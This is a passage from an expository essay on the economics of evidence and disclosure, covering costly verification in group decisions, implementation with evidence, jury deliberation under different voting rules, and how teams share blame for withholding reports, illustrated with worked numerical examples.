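The theorem also covers cases with several posts, which the dean gives to the departments with the highest estimates, and jobs that nobody wants, where people try to prove that they would be bad at them. It relies on the agents' types being independent. If both departments' values depended on student numbers, for example, the dean could use Botany's file to judge Astronomy's claims, and what Astronomy should do would depend on what it expected Botany to show.

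Agents may also want opposite things. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a hospital. After paying an equal share of the cost, each resident gains or loses an amount that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and half of the residents can prove their amount. The town wants to build if the total is positive. Residents can be trusted to say which side they are on, because a supporter who claimed to be an opponent would only make the town less likely to build. A supporter who proves nothing counts as 0.41 and an opponent who proves nothing as −0.41, by the same calculation as before. So one opponent who proves a loss of 0.9 outweighs two supporters who prove nothing, since 0.41 + 0.41 − 0.9 is negative.

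The town can believe these statements because supporters gain more than opponents. But suppose a manager is filling a job, and the people who want it tend to be worse at it than those who don't. If the manager believed what people said about wanting the job, those who wanted it would say they didn't. The manager therefore has to ignore such statements and treat everyone who shows no evidence alike.

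### Votes and claims that somebody can check

The residents controlled their own evidence. Sometimes the decision maker can investigate instead, for example by hiring consultants to check what a board member says. In *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, a group chooses between a new policy and the status quo. Each member's type, t, is what the policy is worth to the decision maker on that member's account, and the decision maker wants to adopt it if the total is positive. Members with higher types favour the policy and those with lower types oppose it. The members have no documents, but the decision maker can learn any member's true type at a cost of c. The best rule works as follows:

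1. Each member votes for or against. A member may also claim a specific value for t.
2. A plain vote has a fixed weight. A specific claim counts for its stated size minus c, and members make one only if it would count for more than a plain vote.
3. The group adopts the policy if the votes in favour outweigh the votes against.
4. The decision maker checks a claim only if it is decisive, meaning that a plain vote from the same member would have led to the other outcome. If the claim is false, the member gets the outcome they didn't want.

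Suppose there are two members, Ines and Omar, whose types are equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. With two members, the paper sets the weight of a plain vote so that the average weight of supporters' votes equals supporters' average type, which is ½. If supporters with types above k make claims, a plain vote must count for k − c, where c is the cost of a check, and the average weight is ½ + k²/2 − c. This equals ½ when k = √(2c). If a check costs 0.08, members with types above 0.4 or below −0.4 make claims, and a plain vote counts for 0.32. In the table, a tie keeps the status quo.

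| Ines | Omar | Weights | Decision | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for | Votes against | 0.32 and −0.32 | Status quo | None |
| Claims 0.7 | Votes against | 0.62 and −0.32 | New policy | Ines |
| Claims 0.7 | Claims −0.9 | 0.62 and −0.82 | Status quo | Omar |
| Claims 0.7 | Votes for | 0.62 and 0.32 | New policy | None |

Ines can't gain by exaggerating when Omar is honest. If her exaggeration would change the decision, the decision maker checks it and keeps the status quo, the same outcome she would have got by being honest. If it wouldn't change the decision, she gains nothing from it.

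But two members who exaggerate together can beat the rule. In the paper's example, three members have types −5, 2 and 2, checks are free, and a plain vote counts for 1. The types sum to −1, so the group should keep the status quo. If only one supporter claims 6, that claim is decisive and the check exposes it. But if both claim 6, neither claim is decisive, because the policy would still pass if either supporter had cast a plain vote instead. So nobody checks the claims and the policy passes.

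The rule also makes some mistakes when everyone is honest. If Ines's type is 0.39 and Omar's is −0.05, both cast plain votes and the group rejects a policy worth 0.34. The decision maker accepts such mistakes to save on checks. Suppose only the very weakest supporters had the lowest chance of getting their way. Raising that chance slightly would hardly ever lead to a wrong decision, because there are few such supporters. But it would make lying less attractive to them, so the decision maker could check everybody else's claims less often. Further increases save more than they lose until a whole range of weak supporters has the same weight.

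In the example with Ines and Omar, the decision maker gains 0.304 on average after subtracting the cost of checks. Using only plain votes would give 0.25, and a rule that made every member state a specific type would give 0.293. If types were known for free, the gain would be 0.333.

For a similar reason, a claim counts for its size minus c. If the group adopts the policy only because Ines claims 0.7, the decision maker has to check her claim, so her support adds only 0.62. The paper applies this reasoning to mergers, where the European Commission considers only efficiency gains that companies can verify. It suggests the Commission might do better to presume a standard gain without documents and check larger claims only when they would change the decision.

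All this assumes that checks never fail. If a check exposes a lie only with probability p, a claim counts for its size minus c/p, and the rule may need to limit how much any claim can count. The decision maker also has to check some claims that aren't decisive. Otherwise members with weak cases would always exaggerate, because being caught would leave them with the same outcome as honesty.

The rule also assumes that members care only about their own types. On a panel where everyone wants the best hire, a member who knows little may prefer to leave the decision to others. The paper suggests that such members could abstain, which would give the decision maker more information without adding any checks.

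### Why checking and disclosure lead to similar rules

If the dean could check departments at a cost instead of waiting for files, the best rule would again have a favoured agent, a department that gets the post unless another claims more than some threshold. If one does, the dean checks the highest claim and, if it is true, gives that department the post. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that a change of variables turns the checking problem into a problem about missing files, which explains the similarity.

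Suppose a department's value is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and a check costs 0.5.

1. The dean has to stop a department worth 1 from claiming to be worth, say, 3. If a claim of 3 wins the post 60 per cent of the time and a claim of 1 wins it 20 per cent of the time, the dean must check claims of 3 at least 40 per cent of the time. In general, the chance of a check must equal the difference between the two chances of winning.
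2. The cost of checks can therefore be built into the departments' values. Each time a department wins, the dean's gain falls by 0.5, so values of 2, 3 and 4 become 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Whenever the dean gives the post more often to departments worth 1, though, every other type needs fewer checks. The value of 1 therefore gets a bonus of 0.5 divided by its probability of ¼, which is 2, and becomes 1 − 0.5 + 2 = 2.5.
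3. The one remaining constraint is that no type may win less often than type 1. The same constraint applies if types 2, 3 and 4 have files and type 1 has none.

Dye's cutoff for these adjusted values is 2, the average for types 1 and 2. The dean therefore values a department at 2 if it claims 1 or 2, at 2.5 if it claims 3, and at 3.5 if it claims 4. The cutoff plus the cost of the check is 2.5, so a rival of the favoured department needs to claim more than 2.5 to win.

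In both problems the dean gives something up to get information. Checks cost money, and getting files requires the dean to make worse decisions than a fully informed dean would. The dean favours the department that is hardest to learn about. When files may be missing, that is the department least likely to have one. When the dean can check, it is the department most expensive to check, if values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and no check costs more than ½. The problems differ on commitment, because a dean who can check but isn't bound to would skip the check.

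### When the agents all know the facts

Sometimes all the agents know the same facts and only the decision maker doesn't, as with the two lawyers who both knew the true damages. The decision maker could then fine everyone whenever their reports disagreed. Telling the truth would be an equilibrium, but so would any lie they all told. Economists say that a rule fully implements a set of decisions if every equilibrium leads to the right decision.

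In *Direct implementation with evidence*, Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2024) give the example of a government that must decide on a development project. A construction firm always wants the largest project, and an environmental organisation always wants none. Both know how serious the threat to the environment is.

| Threat | Right decision | What the firm can prove | What the organisation can prove |
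|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Full project | Nothing | Nothing |
| Medium | Smaller project | "Not low" | Nothing |
| High | No project | "Not low" or "high" | "High" |

In 2012 Elchanan Ben-Porath and Barton Lipman proposed a condition that they called measurability. If two situations call for different decisions, at least one agent must have different evidence in the two. The condition is necessary when agents want the same things in every situation. For instance, if the firm couldn't prove "not low" when the threat was medium, the government couldn't tell low and medium threats apart under any rule, and would have to make the same decision in both.

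Banerjee and colleagues show that the condition is also sufficient if there are at least two agents, each agent can show all their evidence at once, and the government can threaten fines and promise payments. Under their rule, each agent only has to describe the situation and show evidence. The government needs to know the most that the decision could be worth to any agent, but not what the agents want.

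The rule depends on who could refute each lie. Suppose the threat is medium. If the organisation says "low", the firm can refute it, so the government can pay the firm to do so. If the firm says "low", only the firm has the evidence against this, and it benefits from the lie, though a large enough payment outweighs everything it could gain from a bigger project. Nobody can refute a claim that the threat is high, but both agents could prove it if it were true, so their failure to do so shows that it is false. In equilibrium nobody lies, so the government never has to pay or fine anyone. With three or more agents, the government can also make the payments and fines cancel out.

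Kartik and Tercieux (2012) find in *Implementation with Evidence* that evidence often helps only if the decision maker can reward the person who shows it, for example with a payment. Suppose the whole hiring panel knows that B is the better candidate, but only Omar has the file that proves it, and he always prefers A. If A gets the job when nobody shows a file, Omar already has what he wants, and no choice of candidate could persuade him to show the file. Ines and Ruth can say that B is better, but if they always prefer B, they would say so even if A were better.

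Kartik and Tercieux's general condition also covers agents who have time to show only one thing. Suppose two facts, a and b, may each be true, and only Omar can prove them, one at a time. When both are true, anything he shows is something he could also have shown if only one of them were true. If nobody's preferences depend on the facts, the decision when both are true must then be the same as when only a is true or the same as when only b is. A second member with the same evidence would solve the problem, because one of them could prove a and the other b. (The decision maker might also ask Omar for one of the proofs at random, as in the audition.)

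They also find that a small preference for honesty can substitute for evidence. If there are at least three agents with sufficiently different interests, and in every situation at least one of them slightly prefers telling the truth, a decision maker can implement any set of decisions.

These results assume that everyone knows what evidence each agent has. Banerjee and Chen (2022) drop that assumption in *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence*. In their example, a court wants to award more for high damages than for medium ones. Both litigants know the true level. When damages are medium, the plaintiff has a 60 per cent chance of having a document that rules out low damages. The chance is 40 per cent when damages are high. The defendant never has evidence.

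The court can't tell the two situations apart, even though they produce different evidence. When damages are medium, the plaintiff can claim that they are high and hold back the document one time in three, so that it turns up 40 per cent of the time, as it does when damages are high. A rule that worked for high damages would have to award the high amount whether or not the document turned up, so the plaintiff would lose nothing by holding it back. Banerjee and Chen call this strategy a perfect deception. They prove that full implementation is possible exactly when the right decision is the same in any two situations where a perfect deception can make one look like the other.

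A little extra evidence is enough to prevent the deception. Suppose that when damages are high, the plaintiff has conclusive proof of this 5 per cent of the time. Whenever the plaintiff claims high damages, the court can offer the defendant a bet that pays 0.04 if no conclusive proof appears and costs 1 if it does. If damages are high, the defendant would lose 0.012 on average by accepting. If they are medium, the proof can't exist, so the defendant would gain 0.04. The defendant therefore accepts the bet only when the plaintiff is lying.

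## Committees that share evidence and then vote

In most of the cases so far, a separate decision maker has chosen how to respond to the agents. Many juries and boards have no such person. Their members choose what evidence to show each other, and then they vote. Often the only rule they have agreed on in advance is how many votes it takes to change the status quo. That number affects what members disclose because it determines when a disclosure can change the result.

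### Votes that change the result

Suppose Ines, Omar and Ruth are jurors, and the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Each juror has privately noticed one clue, which points to guilt or to innocence and is right more often than not. They agree about what the clues mean but disagree about how many must point to guilt before they should convict. Ines and Omar want to convict only if all three do, while Ruth wants to convict if at least one does.

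In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) use a jury like this to show what can go wrong when people vote without talking first. Suppose a conviction has to be unanimous and each juror votes the way their own clue points. The jury then convicts only if all three clues point to guilt, just as it would if everyone had seen all the clues. But Ruth's vote changes the result only if Ines and Omar both vote to convict, which means that both of their clues point to guilt. In that case Ruth wants a conviction whatever her own clue is, so she always votes to convict. As a result, the jury sometimes convicts a defendant whom Ines and Omar would have acquitted if they had known her clue.

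Economists call a vote or disclosure pivotal if it changes the group's outcome. Ruth needs to consider only the cases in which her vote is pivotal, and from those she can infer something about what the others have seen.

Majority rule has a similar problem. If everyone votes the way their clue points, a vote decides the verdict only when the other two jurors disagree, which means one has a guilty clue and the other an innocent one. Ines and Omar each infer that there is at least one innocent clue and vote to acquit, while Ruth infers that there is at least one guilty clue and votes to convict. If all three reason this way, the jury always acquits, even when every clue points to guilt.

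### Discussion without proof

Talking first doesn't always solve the problem if jurors can't prove what they have seen. In 2000 Peter Coughlan modelled discussion as a straw poll, in which jurors say which way their clues point before the real vote. If jurors are known to want the same decision once all the clues are shared, the poll can reveal the clues under any voting rule. If they are known to want different decisions, full honesty isn't an equilibrium under any rule. For example, Ruth's report matters only when Ines and Omar both have guilty clues, and in that case she wants a conviction, so she reports a guilty clue whatever she has seen. Ines and Omar know this, so they learn nothing from her report.

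Austen-Smith and Feddersen show that the jurors may do better if they don't know each other's preferences. Suppose the jury decides by majority, and Ruth, who has an innocent clue, considers reporting a guilty one. If the others are honest, her lie changes the result in only two cases:

- Ines and Omar are both cautious and both have guilty clues. The lie persuades them to convict, which Ruth wants.
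- Ines and Omar are both eager and both have innocent clues. The lie persuades them to convict when all three clues point to innocence, which not even Ruth wants.

Let q be the probability that a juror is cautious and p the probability that a clue is right. Given her own clue, Ruth gains from dishonesty with probability q²·p(1 − p) and loses with probability (1 − q)²·[p³ + (1 − p)³]. If she minds both mistakes equally, she is honest as long as the loss is at least as likely as the gain. When q is ½ and p is 0.8, the loss has a probability of 13 per cent and the gain 4 per cent, so she tells the truth. A cautious juror with a guilty clue has the opposite temptation, so honest discussion also requires that q not be too low.

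| How often a clue is right | Chance that a juror is cautious, if honest discussion is to work |
|---|---|
| 60% | 48% to 52% |
| 80% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 26% to 74% |

Better clues widen the range because they make the others more likely to have seen the same thing as Ruth. If her lie matters, it will then probably mislead people who share her preferences.

Under unanimity, Ruth's veto removes this risk. She can falsely report a guilty clue, listen to the others, and vote to acquit if all the clues turn out to point to innocence. If she ends up wanting a conviction, the lie can only have helped. She therefore lies no matter how accurate the clues are.

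Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove more generally that, under unanimity, a fully honest discussion is possible only if members would always agree on the decision once they had the same information. The theorem assumes that every combination of clues and preferences is possible, that some set of clues would persuade everyone to change the status quo, and that members agree about which way each clue points. Any committee that can have a fully honest discussion under unanimity can also have one under every other rule, but the reverse isn't true. Their earlier paper, *Deliberation and Voting Rules*, compares discussions under majority rule and unanimity and finds that majority rule generally leads to more sharing and fewer mistakes.

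A committee may therefore learn less if it makes members declare their biases before the discussion. The others then know exactly when a member would gain from lying, and the member knows whom a lie would persuade.

The choice among voting rules matters less in *Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2007), which shows that once members can talk, all the rules that give nobody a veto allow the same set of outcomes. If everyone votes the way the discussion suggested, no single vote can change the outcome, so nobody gains by voting differently. Austen-Smith and Feddersen exclude equilibria that depend on people voting against their own preferences when their votes can't matter. Even if those equilibria are allowed, unanimity remains a special case because it gives every member a veto.

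### When members can prove what they know

Evidence reverses these conclusions. Suppose everyone knows that each juror has a clue, and a juror whose clue points to guilt can prove it, perhaps by showing the others a photograph. Mathis (2011) finds in *Deliberation with Evidence* that unanimity is the only rule that always supports full disclosure when members can prove what they know.

The reasoning uses sceptical beliefs, as in the example of Lena's salary. The jurors assume that anyone who shows nothing has an innocent clue.

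1. A juror with an innocent clue gains nothing by hiding it, since the others assume it anyway. She can't pretend to have a guilty clue, because she would have to show it.
2. A juror with a guilty clue changes the result by hiding it only if the jury would otherwise have convicted. But the jury convicts only if she votes for it, so hiding the clue would prevent a conviction that she wanted.

Ines and Omar can safely show a guilty clue because each can veto a conviction. The same veto power made it safe for Ruth to lie. Members need to be able to prove only guilty clues for this argument to hold. *Deliberation with Partially Verifiable Information* (Mathis, 2006) likewise finds that unanimity works under weaker conditions than other rules when members can certify information that favours changing the status quo.

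Under majority rule the second step fails. If Ines has a guilty clue and suspects that the other two are eager, she may hide it, because they could outvote her once they saw it. The jurors could instead treat silence as a sign of a guilty clue, but then an eager juror with an innocent clue has a reason to hide it. Hiding carries risks in either case, so majority rule supports full disclosure only sometimes.

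In this example the difficulty disappears if everyone knows who is cautious and who is eager. The others can then assume that a silent cautious juror has a guilty clue and that a silent eager juror has an innocent one. The theorem of Hagenbach and colleagues uses the same kind of scepticism, which requires knowing what each agent wants. Mathis finds that uncertainty about preferences prevents full disclosure under fairly general conditions. A known bias therefore helps others interpret silence when people have evidence, even though it gives others no reason to believe claims that can't be proved.

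### Members who may know nothing

That argument assumes everyone knows that each juror has some evidence. But a juror may have noticed nothing and have no way to prove it. A silent juror may therefore have nothing to disclose, like the managers in Dye's model who may have no forecast.

Suppose each juror has a guilty clue, an innocent clue or a blank (no useful information). They can show a clue or pretend to have a blank, but they can't invent a clue. Ines and Omar will convict on one guilty clue if nothing contradicts it, or on two guilty clues whatever the third juror has. Ruth wants a conviction whenever there is at least one guilty clue. Ines has a guilty clue, Omar has a blank and Ruth has an innocent clue.

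| What Ruth does | What the jury sees | Ines and Omar | Ruth | Result under majority or unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows her clue | Guilty, blank, innocent | Acquit | Convicts | Acquittal |
| Shows nothing | Guilty, blank, blank | Convict | Convicts | Conviction |

If the jurors expected full disclosure, they would take Ruth's silence to mean that she had a blank, so hiding an innocent clue would sometimes get her the conviction she wants. Hiding it would never hurt her, because she wants an acquittal only when there are no guilty clues, and nobody would then vote to convict anyway. Full disclosure is therefore not an equilibrium.

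The argument extends to committees of any odd size above one and to every voting rule. If conviction requires at least two votes, a juror like Ruth is enough to break full disclosure. If a single vote is enough to convict, full disclosure breaks down because of a juror who wants a conviction only when every clue points to guilt. That juror hides a guilty clue to stop the others from convicting on slightly weaker evidence. Hiding it is also riskless, because if everyone else shows a guilty clue, the juror can convict alone.

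The theorem assumes that members agree about which way each clue points, that nobody wants to convict without any clues, that nobody wants the same result whatever the clues, and that every kind of member who meets those conditions might be on the committee. It relies heavily on the last assumption, which allows for members like Ruth. If clues are right 60 per cent of the time, one guilty clue and two innocent ones leave a 40 per cent chance of guilt. Ruth would convict in that case, yet she would acquit if there were no clues, when the chance of guilt is 50 per cent. Her preferences therefore depend on the amount of evidence as well as the likelihood of guilt. Some people may well feel that way, since a conviction is easier to accept when others have contributed evidence to it, but economists don't usually assume such preferences.

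Full disclosure can fail without it. Suppose jurors care only about the probability of guilt. A cautious juror convicts if it is above 65 per cent and an eager one if it is above 35 per cent. Each juror is equally likely to be either, clues are right 60 per cent of the time, and each juror has one 80 per cent of the time. The jury decides by majority. An eager juror with an innocent clue considers hiding it, and expects the others to be honest. As before, only two cases matter:

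- The other two are cautious and have guilty clues. If she hides her clue, they put the probability of guilt at 69 per cent and convict. If she shows it, they put it at 60 per cent and acquit. She wants the conviction.
- The other two are eager, and one has an innocent clue and the other a blank. If she hides her clue, they put the probability at 40 per cent and convict. If she shows it, they put it at 31 per cent and acquit. She wants the acquittal.

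Both cases have a probability of about 4 per cent. In the case where hiding the clue helps, the probability of guilt is far above her threshold of 35 per cent, while in the case where hiding it hurts, the probability is just below the threshold. Her expected gain from hiding the clue is therefore more than five times her expected loss. She does better by disclosing it only if jurors have clues less than about 42 per cent of the time, because hiding hurts only when one of the others has a blank.

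If jurors expect members who are eager to convict to hide innocent clues, they will suspect that a silent juror may be hiding one. A juror who has nothing to share then looks like someone hiding an innocent clue, and the jury may acquit when the full evidence would have led it to convict. This can happen even when nobody on that jury is hiding anything. Unanimity and majority rule both have this problem, so neither is clearly better.

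### Experts who don't vote

*Deliberation, disclosure of information, and voting* (Jackson and Tan, 2013) studies voters who consult experts outside the committee who hold evidence, then choose between two options. Unanimity can lead to more disclosure than majority rule and to higher total utility for the voters. But the rule that leads to the most disclosure isn't always best for voters.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Ines, Omar and Ruth are voting on a bypass, and an engineer who always wants it built has a report on the plans. The report is equally likely to rate the plans poor, fair or excellent, and the engineer can at no cost prove which rating it gives. The table shows each voter's gain from the bypass compared with not building it.

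| Report | Ines | Omar | Ruth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | −1 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Fair | 4 | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| Excellent | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |

Under majority rule the engineer needs only Ines's and Omar's votes. Each expects to gain 2.33 from the bypass, so they vote for it without seeing the report, and the engineer has no reason to show it. The bypass always goes ahead, and the voters' total gain averages 3.67. In another equilibrium, Ines and Omar treat silence as bad news, as in the hiring examples with a fixed salary.

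Under unanimity, the engineer also has to persuade Ruth, who votes in favour only if the report is excellent. The engineer therefore shows the report when it is excellent, and the voters learn more than under majority rule. But Ruth blocks the bypass whenever the report is fair, although Ines and Omar would gain more than she would lose. The total gain averages only 3.

If a poor report meant a loss of 3 for Ines and Omar instead of 1, they would still approve the bypass without seeing the report, but the average total gain under majority rule would drop to 2.33. Unanimity would then be better for both disclosure and total gain. A voting rule affects both what experts disclose and how voters use the information, and improving one can worsen the other. Jackson and Tan also find that disclosure is nearly complete in a large enough society.

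With more than two options, a committee may have to give its experts some extra power to get them to share evidence. In an example adapted from Barberà and Nicolò's *Information Disclosure with Many Alternatives* (2021), five councillors choose among five sizes for a new school. Councillor 1 prefers size 1, councillor 2 prefers size 2, and so on, and the council picks the middle preference, which is size 3. Councillors 2 and 4 have both read a report that would make the other three prefer size 1. If either showed it, the preferences would be 1, 1, 1, 2 and 4, and the council would choose size 1. Councillors 2 and 4 both prefer size 3 to size 1, so neither shows the report.

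Now suppose the council can choose the middle preference only if it lies between the two experts' preferences, and otherwise takes whichever expert's preference is closer to it. If the report is disclosed, the council chooses size 2, which is councillor 2's favourite, so councillor 2 discloses it. Barberà and Nicolò prove that a similar protection is enough for disclosure in general when all the experts know the same things. If new information changes only the other members' preferences, the resulting change in the decision must never harm every expert at once. This protection gives the experts less reason to withhold evidence, but it also gives them more influence. In the example, a fully informed council chooses size 2 although three of its five members want size 1.

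If the council doesn't know who its experts are, no voting rule guarantees that members will disclose all relevant evidence. When preferences can be ordered along a line, such as from smaller to larger schools, majority voting does better than any other rule.

### Speaking up only to disagree

So far, members have considered how a disclosure would change the result. Members of real committees may follow a simpler habit and produce their evidence only when they think the group is making a mistake. Members behave this way in Bauer and Haret's model, described at the start. They vote for whichever option they have more facts for, dissenters show the facts that support their own choice, and everyone votes again until nobody disagrees or the dissenters have nothing new to show. Members want the group to be right, and they believe every fact they see. Each fact counts equally, so the better option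 is the one with more facts supporting it overall.

In the example with three members, the majority favored the better option until one dissenter showed two facts that led all three to favor the worse one. The other two members kept their four facts for the better option private. If one of them had then shown their two, the other would have had four facts for the better option and three against it, and the original dissenter would have had three for it and two against. The better option would then have won by two votes to one. But both members had just changed their minds, so neither saw a mistake to correct.

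*Deliberation as Evidence Disclosure* (Chingoma and Haret, 2023) studies how large an advantage the better option needs when each fact belongs to exactly one member. If members speak up only for an option they think is strictly better than the leading one, the group is certain to end up right only if the better option has at least n times as many facts as the worse one, where n is the number of members. With three members and four facts for the worse option, the better option would need twelve. The worst case is when one member has all the facts for the worse option and the facts for the better one are spread evenly. Each member then needs at least four facts of their own to withstand the four that that member shows.

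That guarantee holds for every possible distribution of facts. Bauer and Haret ask what usually happens when a very large group collects its facts at random. There are m facts in total, and w of them, fewer than half, favour the worse option. Each member independently finds k facts, where k is odd so that nobody starts out undecided. The theorem covers at most two rounds of disclosure.

At the first vote, each member is more likely than not to favour the better option, so by the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785, a very large group almost certainly chooses it. But unless k is at least 2w, some members favour the worse option, and in a large enough group these dissenters together hold every fact that supports it. Once they have disclosed all w facts, a member still favours the better option only if they personally found more than w facts for it.

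If k is no larger than w, nobody can have found enough facts to keep supporting the better option, so the whole group switches to the worse one. If k is somewhat larger, most members switch but a few well-informed ones hold out. Because they are now the dissenters, they show all the facts for the better option, and everyone switches back. If k is larger still, most members never switch.

For 100 facts, of which 60 favour the better option and 40 the worse one, this gives:

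| Facts each member finds | First vote | After the first disclosures | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 39 | Better | Everyone for the worse | Worse |
| 41 to 63 | Better | Most for the worse | Better |
| 69 to 79 | Better | Most for the better | Better |
| 81 or more | Everyone for the better | No disclosures | Better |

The theorem doesn't cover 65 and 67, where the vote after the first disclosures is too close to predict. It is also less reassuring than it looks, because each member must find more than 40 per cent of all the relevant facts before discussion is safe. If they find fewer, the group would do better to vote without discussion. Bauer and Haret acknowledge that small values of k are probably more realistic.

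The simulations vary how easy facts are to find. When each member finds few facts and all facts are equally easy to find, the group is almost always wrong, as the theorem predicts. The group does much better when facts for the better option are somewhat harder to find, with about 30 to 50 per cent of the search probability falling on them. Supporters of the better option then start out as a minority, and because the minority is the side that speaks, they share their facts in the first round, which usually decides the outcome. If those facts are very hard to find, the better option has too few supporters to recover, and if they are very easy to find, nearly everyone supports it from the start.

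These results come from the rule that only dissenters speak, since a large group that shared all its facts would choose correctly. The model leaves out members who act strategically or reject other people's evidence. It also assumes that speaking takes no effort, though members who found it an effort might leave it to others. But the model's one-sided sharing resembles what psychologists have found in experiments with groups whose members hold different facts.

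Changing who speaks, and when, can help. Bauer and Haret favour procedures that allow replies, such as the discussions among reviewers at computer science conferences. They contrast these with Google Maps, where a business can answer a customer's review but the customer can't reply. Replies matter in their model because the second round of disclosure keeps the group from deciding badly.

Chingoma and Haret study groups whose members take turns naming the option they support and showing one fact for it. If nobody is undecided and the count of nominations restarts each round, the group chooses the better option when supporters of the worse one speak first. A chair would need to know which option was better to arrange this order. If the count instead carries over between rounds and members may abstain, any speaking order works, provided that members will speak up for an option they think is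 only as good as the leading one.

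## Joint disclosure, reputation and blame

Unlike the jurors in the previous section, who cared about the verdict, some people who hold evidence care more about how it affects their reputation with outsiders. Onuchic and Ramos (2023), in *Disclosure and Incentives in Teams*, study teams that must settle on a single disclosure. In one of their examples, launching a technically impressive but badly packaged product would improve the engineers' reputations and hurt the marketers', so the two sides disagree about whether to launch it.

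### One report about two people

Suppose Ruth and Omar ran a training scheme together, and an evaluation gives each of them a score. The scores are independent, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Their employer knows the evaluation exists. Ruth and Omar can publish all of it or none of it, and each wants the employer's estimate of their own score to be as high as possible.

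If Ruth could publish alone, unraveling would work as it did for Lena's salary. Suppose instead that both have to agree. Let v be the employer's estimate of each score when they publish nothing. Ruth agrees to publish if her score is above v, and Omar does the same with his. From Ruth's point of view, silence can come about in two ways:

- Her score is below v. This has probability v, and her score is then v/2 on average.
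- Her score is above v but Omar's is below it. This has probability v(1 − v), and her score is then (1 + v)/2 on average.

The employer's estimate must equal the average over both cases:

v = [v·v/2 + v(1 − v)·(1 + v)/2] / [v + v(1 − v)]

Dividing the top and bottom by v and multiplying out gives v² − 3v + 1 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38. The evaluation becomes public only if both scores are above this value, which happens about 38 per cent of the time.

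Unraveling stops because the employer can't assume the worst about Ruth when the team stays silent. In 38 per cent of silences, she wanted to publish and Omar refused. His veto has the same effect as missing evidence in Dye's model. If Ruth and Omar always had the same score, they would always agree, and the team would disclose everything, as a single person would.

### Full disclosure as a second equilibrium

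Full disclosure is also an equilibrium. If the employer would respond to silence by assuming the worst about both team members, neither gains by blocking disclosure. They always publish, so the employer never sees evidence against this assumption. Onuchic and Ramos prove that such an equilibrium exists whatever procedure the team uses to decide on disclosure, and then ask whether the employer's assumption is reasonable.

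Suppose Ruth and Omar normally publish everything, but very occasionally one of them blocks publication because their own score is close to 0. The employer can't tell who blocked it. The blocker's score is about 0 and the other's averages ½, so the employer should estimate ¼ for each. Ruth and Omar would then each block publication whenever their own score was below ¼, which raises the employer's estimate when nothing is published to 0.34. Blocking scores below 0.34 raises it to 0.37, and the estimate converges to 0.38.

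Onuchic and Ramos's test rules out full disclosure when it takes more members to publish a result than to block it. In a team of six, full disclosure passes if any three members can publish, but not if it takes four. Even with three, the team hides some results in another equilibrium. Full disclosure is the only equilibrium if every member can publish alone. A later version of the paper, *Disclosure by Groups* (2025), finds that full disclosure typically also fails sequential equilibrium, a standard test that requires beliefs after an unexpected event to be consistent with small mistakes having caused it.

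Like Austen-Smith and Feddersen, Onuchic and Ramos exclude equilibria in which members recommend against their own wishes because their recommendations can't change the result. Otherwise Ruth and Omar could both block an excellent evaluation just because each expected the other to.

### Who gets the blame

Real teams use many procedures to decide what to disclose. In 2017–18, the US Senate's Special Committee on Aging needed majority approval to print findings, while either the chairman or the vice-chairman of the Select Committee on Ethics could release its reports. The table shows what the employer should think of Ruth and Omar if the team discloses nothing under each of four procedures.

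| Who decides | Estimate of Ruth's score | Estimate of Omar's score |
|---|---|---|
| Either can publish alone | 0 | 0 |
| If they disagree, a coin toss decides | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Both must agree | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Ruth decides 99% of the time, Omar 1% | 0.07 | 0.48 |

If Ruth nearly always decides, silence almost certainly means that she refused, so the employer thinks badly of her. The employer learns little about Omar, so the estimate of him stays close to the average of 0.5. Onuchic and Ramos prove in general that a member who gains power over disclosure also gets more of the blame for silence. But the total blame isn't fixed. If either member can publish alone, silence means that both refused, and the employer assumes the worst about both.

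### What blame does to effort

The procedure also affects how hard people work. Suppose each score is now either 1 or 0. Ruth and Omar secretly choose whether to make an effort, and the employer expects both to do so. In one case, each person's effort raises their own chance of a 1 from ¼ to ¾. In a second case, it raises the other person's chance by the same amount.

When either Ruth or Omar can publish alone, the employer always learns both scores. Ruth gains 0.5 from effort that improves her own score and nothing from effort that improves Omar's.

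When both must agree, they publish only if both scores are 1. If both have worked, this happens 9 times in 16. In 3 of the other 7 cases, Ruth's score is 1, so the employer estimates her score at 3/7 when they publish nothing. If she doesn't work, the chance of two 1s falls to 3 in 16, whichever score her effort would have improved. Effort is therefore worth (9/16 − 3/16) × (1 − 3/7), or about 0.21, to her.

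| Whose score the effort improves | Ruth's gain if either can publish alone | Ruth's gain if both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Her own | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Omar's | 0 | 0.21 |

Ruth works to improve Omar's score in the second case because the employer would otherwise blame her for his failure. If she shirked, then in 9 out of 13 silences her own score would be 1, but the employer, who expects her to have worked, would estimate the probability at only 3/7. When effort improves her own score, the employer's mistake would help her if she shirked, because her score would be 1 in just one of 13 silences and the employer's estimate would still be 3/7.

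Onuchic and Ramos show that if effort helps only the person who makes it, letting each member publish alone encourages effort at least as well as any other procedure. If effort helps only colleagues, requiring everyone's agreement does better than any procedure that lets some member publish alone. They compare procedures by whether an equilibrium exists in which everyone works, so the team might still end up in a worse one. They link publishing alone to firms that practise radical transparency, and requiring agreement to firms that avoid assigning blame, but they don't test whether firms choose these cultures for their effect on effort.

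### A laboratory test

Avoyan and Onuchic, in *How Do Groups Speak and How Are They Understood?*, tested the predictions about blame on 224 people at Indiana University in 2024. In each round, a computer dealt two group members one card each, numbered from 0 to 10. Each saw only their own card and recommended reporting both cards or neither. A third person, the evaluator, then either saw the cards or learned that the group had not reported them, and guessed the value of each. Evaluators earned more for accurate guesses, and members earned more when the evaluator guessed a higher value for their own card.

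Everyone knew which procedure their group used. Participants kept the same procedure and role for 30 rounds but changed partners every round. In a separate treatment, one person with one card decided alone. The table converts the paper's measure of scepticism into average guesses after silence.

| Who decides | Whose card | Prediction | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with no group | That person's | 0 | 2.8 |
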